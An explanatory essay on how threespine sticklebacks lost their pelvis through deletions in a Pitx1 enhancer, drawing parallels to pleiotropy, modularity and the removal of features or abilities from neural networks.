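Threespine sticklebacks are small fish with bony armour. Marine sticklebacks have a pelvic girdle with two spines, which corresponds to the hind limbs of land animals. Sticklebacks colonised new lakes and streams after the last Ice Age, and more than 100 freshwater populations have since reduced or lost the pelvis, according to *(Non)Parallel developmental mechanisms in vertebrate appendage reduction and loss*. Spines may be a disadvantage where calcium is scarce or where predatory insects can seize young fish by them.

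The gene behind most of these losses is *Pitx1*, whose protein controls the activity of other genes. It helps build the hind limbs, but also the jaw and pituitary gland. Thompson, Capellini and colleagues (2018) point out in *A novel enhancer near the Pitx1 gene influences development and evolution* that mice without the gene die soon after birth with cleft palates and abnormal pituitaries. A fish that lost its pelvis by losing *Pitx1* would probably not survive either.

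In 2010 Chan and colleagues showed how the fish lose the pelvis while keeping the gene. Science in the Classroom's *What the pelvis can teach us about evolution* reprints their paper with notes on each experiment.

1. Find the gene. Breeding experiments had already traced more than two thirds of the variation in pelvic size to a region of one chromosome that contains *Pitx1*. The gene encoded the same protein in fish with and without a pelvis, but in fish without one it was almost inactive in the tissue where the pelvis should form.
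2. Rule out an indirect cause. The gene might have been inactive only because no pelvis was forming. The researchers therefore crossed the two kinds of fish, producing hybrids that grew a pelvis and had one copy of *Pitx1* from each parent. In the hybrids' pelvis, the copy from the parent without a pelvis was much less active than the other. In the head, both were equally active. The cause therefore had to lie in the DNA close to that copy.
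3. Find the switch. They attached pieces of nearby DNA from a marine fish to a gene for a glowing protein and injected them into eggs. A piece 501 base pairs long made the developing pelvis glow in seven of nine cases, but not the jaw or pituitary. DNA of this kind, which turns on a gene in particular tissues, is called an enhancer, and they named this one *Pel*. The same region from a population without a pelvis had a large deletion and produced no glow there in eight attempts.
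4. Put the switch back. They injected *Pitx1* together with the marine switch into eggs from a lake population that doesn't grow pelvic spines. Fish that took up the DNA developed spines, and two that they examined as adults had a large, complex girdle.
5. Look for the same change elsewhere. Of 13 populations with a reduced pelvis, nine had deletions at this spot. The deletions had different lengths and end points, so most of them probably arose independently.

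Deleting *Pel* stops *Pitx1* from working in the pelvis but not in the jaw or pituitary, where other switches activate it. The fourth experiment also shows that the lake fish still had the rest of the genetic machinery for building spines, since restoring the activity of one gene brought the spines back. Similarly, brief retraining can bring back knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed.

The deletion may also recur because it happens easily. *Fragile DNA contributes to repeated evolution* (Kratochwil and Meyer, 2019) describes an experiment in which DNA from this region broke 25 to 50 times more often when it came from marine fish than when it came from lake fish that had lost the switch. So the number of separate losses doesn't measure how harmless the deletion is. However, *Whole-genome Comparisons Identify Repeated Regulatory Changes Underlying Convergent Appendage Evolution* (Chen,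 Turakhia and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 fish species and found separate deletions in the same switch in pufferfish and pipefish, which are only distantly related to sticklebacks and also lack pelvic fins.

Some switches are themselves pleiotropic. Thompson and colleagues found a second switch, *PelB*, which in sticklebacks is active in both the pelvis and the jaw. In Paxton Lake in Canada, where most bottom-feeding sticklebacks have no pelvic bones, both switches are damaged. The lake version of *PelB* still worked in the jaw but only weakly in the pelvis, and it had become active in the rays of the front fins.

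### When separate parts evolve

Computer simulations can test whether selection itself produces this kind of separation. Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011), in *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, evolved small neural networks with one input, one output and 4 to 19 nodes. A network's fitness depended on how closely its output followed a target curve at 100 input values, and the hardest targets had the most bends. In each generation, the 500 networks in a population reproduced according to their fitness, and each had a 1% chance of a random change to one of its weights. Most populations evolved for up to 10 million generations.

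To measure pleiotropy, Le Nagard and colleagues treated the output at each of the 100 inputs as a separate trait and changed the weights at random. A weight scores 100 if it affects all 100 traits equally, and 3 if it affects only three traits, all equally. Networks facing harder targets evolved weights with narrower effects. On one target of medium difficulty, networks exceeded 40% of the maximum fitness only if their average score was below 45. Of 1,368 networks, 1,296 were more modular than expected by chance, although the researchers warn that the statistic needs further study.

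When networks were moved from the hardest target to an easier one, the number of independent traits gradually fell, which suggests that keeping traits independent has a disadvantage. The traits in this simulation are all points on the same curve, so it shows weights specialising within one task but doesn't show that separate tasks end up in separate parts of the network.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), networks evolved to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of an artificial retina. Penalising connections made the networks more modular and improved their performance. As a by-product, the modular networks also adapted faster when the task switched between finding an object on either side and finding one on both sides. They took 12 generations, compared with 222 for the others, according to *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022).

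### Genes and weights compared

| | Organisms | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part | Gene | Weight, neuron or direction |
| What depends on it | Traits, such as a jaw or a pelvis | Features and abilities |
| Source of change | Random mutation | Training steps that lower the loss, or an engineer's edit |
| Test of each change | Survival and reproduction | The loss in training, or an engineer's chosen tests |
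| Separate control | Switches for particular tissues | Usually only whether a neuron is active on a given input |
| Spare parts | Additional switches or genes | Duplicate neurons and other compensating parts |

The comparison is weakest in how changes arise. Fisher's formula assumes mutations in random directions, while a training step follows the gradient. A small enough step lowers the loss on the examples used to calculate the gradient, however many features the network has. The formula's percentages therefore apply to networks that evolve by random changes, like those of Le Nagard and colleagues, but not to ordinary training. Rounding a network's weights is more like a mutation, but a trained network is already near its optimum for the training data. Near the optimum, Fisher's model correctly predicts that random changes do harm, but little more.

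Survival depends on all of a mutation's effects, including any that a biologist wouldn't think to measure. An engineer removing a feature from a neural network checks only some of the network's abilities, and can accept a removal that does as much damage as a mutation that would kill a fish. Natural selection also removes a trait only if losing it is an advantage, while an engineer may remove an ability because it is useful to people who would misuse it.

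The stickleback's switch suggests a more specific way to remove a feature. In the earlier example, a network carries digits the same way for prices and dates. Suppose that different weights bring the two kinds of number to one shared group of neurons. Deleting the group would be like deleting *Pitx1*, while deleting only the weights that bring in prices would be like deleting *Pel* and would leave dates alone. An experiment could compare the two deletions after each had reduced the ability to handle prices by the same amount. Deleting the weights would do less damage to other abilities only if the incoming weights were separate, and *PelB* is an example of a switch that isn't. SGTM, the training method that reserves neurons for one subject, is designed to create a separate route.

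Redundancy can hide the importance of a deleted part in organisms, as self-repair can in language models. When Thompson and colleagues deleted *PelB* from mice, the activity of *Pitx1* in the developing hind limbs fell only to about 85% of normal, and the main result was slightly shorter foot bones. Other control regions evidently kept *Pitx1* active. The deletion had a larger effect when the mice also had only one working copy of *Pitx1*, and these animals had no kneecaps. *Redundant and Singular Regulatory Elements Underlie the Rapidly Evolving Pigmentation of Drosophila* describes control regions with and without backups in fruit flies, so redundancy has to be tested case by case there too.

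### Does training favour separate parts?

Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for being easy to edit later, and *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that it can even favour shared representations. But interference between features raises the loss, which creates some pressure to keep them apart.

In several recent experiments, neural networks partly separated tasks without anyone assigning tasks to neurons. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) followed 14 tasks through every step of training a language model with about 410 million parameters. Groups of neurons specialised early and moved away from their starting pattern only in areas where the model's loss was falling. Avoiding interference is a plausible reason, but the experiment didn't vary the amount of interference. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) extracted parts of trained networks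 that did better on their own tasks than on others, although the parts shared some structure.

The result also depends on how researchers look for modules. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tests a proposed division of a network by ablating its parts and counting the collateral damage, and argues against requiring each task to have its own set of neurons. Designers can also add pressure toward modularity. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), a penalty inspired by noise in biological neurons made the connections more modular, as the connection cost did in the evolved networks.

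### Where the comparison makes predictions

The work on gene-level complexity suggests measuring entanglement separately for each feature. A network with a million features may still have some that can be removed with little damage to the rest, just as an animal species with thousands of traits can evolve to lose its pelvis. Consistent with this, removing castles from an image generator did less damage than removing dogs from the same network. The yeast results suggest testing each removal in many contexts, because side effects that are absent in one may appear in another. Neither suggestion assumes that networks evolve as organisms do.

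Pleiotropy can explain why a harmful feature persists in a neural network only while further training penalises that feature. A finished network's weights no longer change, so the feature would remain whether or not it shared weights with anything useful. Researchers could test the explanation by applying the same penalty to many features and recording how long each one lasts, then ablating the same features in an untouched copy of the network and measuring the damage to everything else. If sharing weights keeps features in place, removing the features that last longest should also do the most damage.
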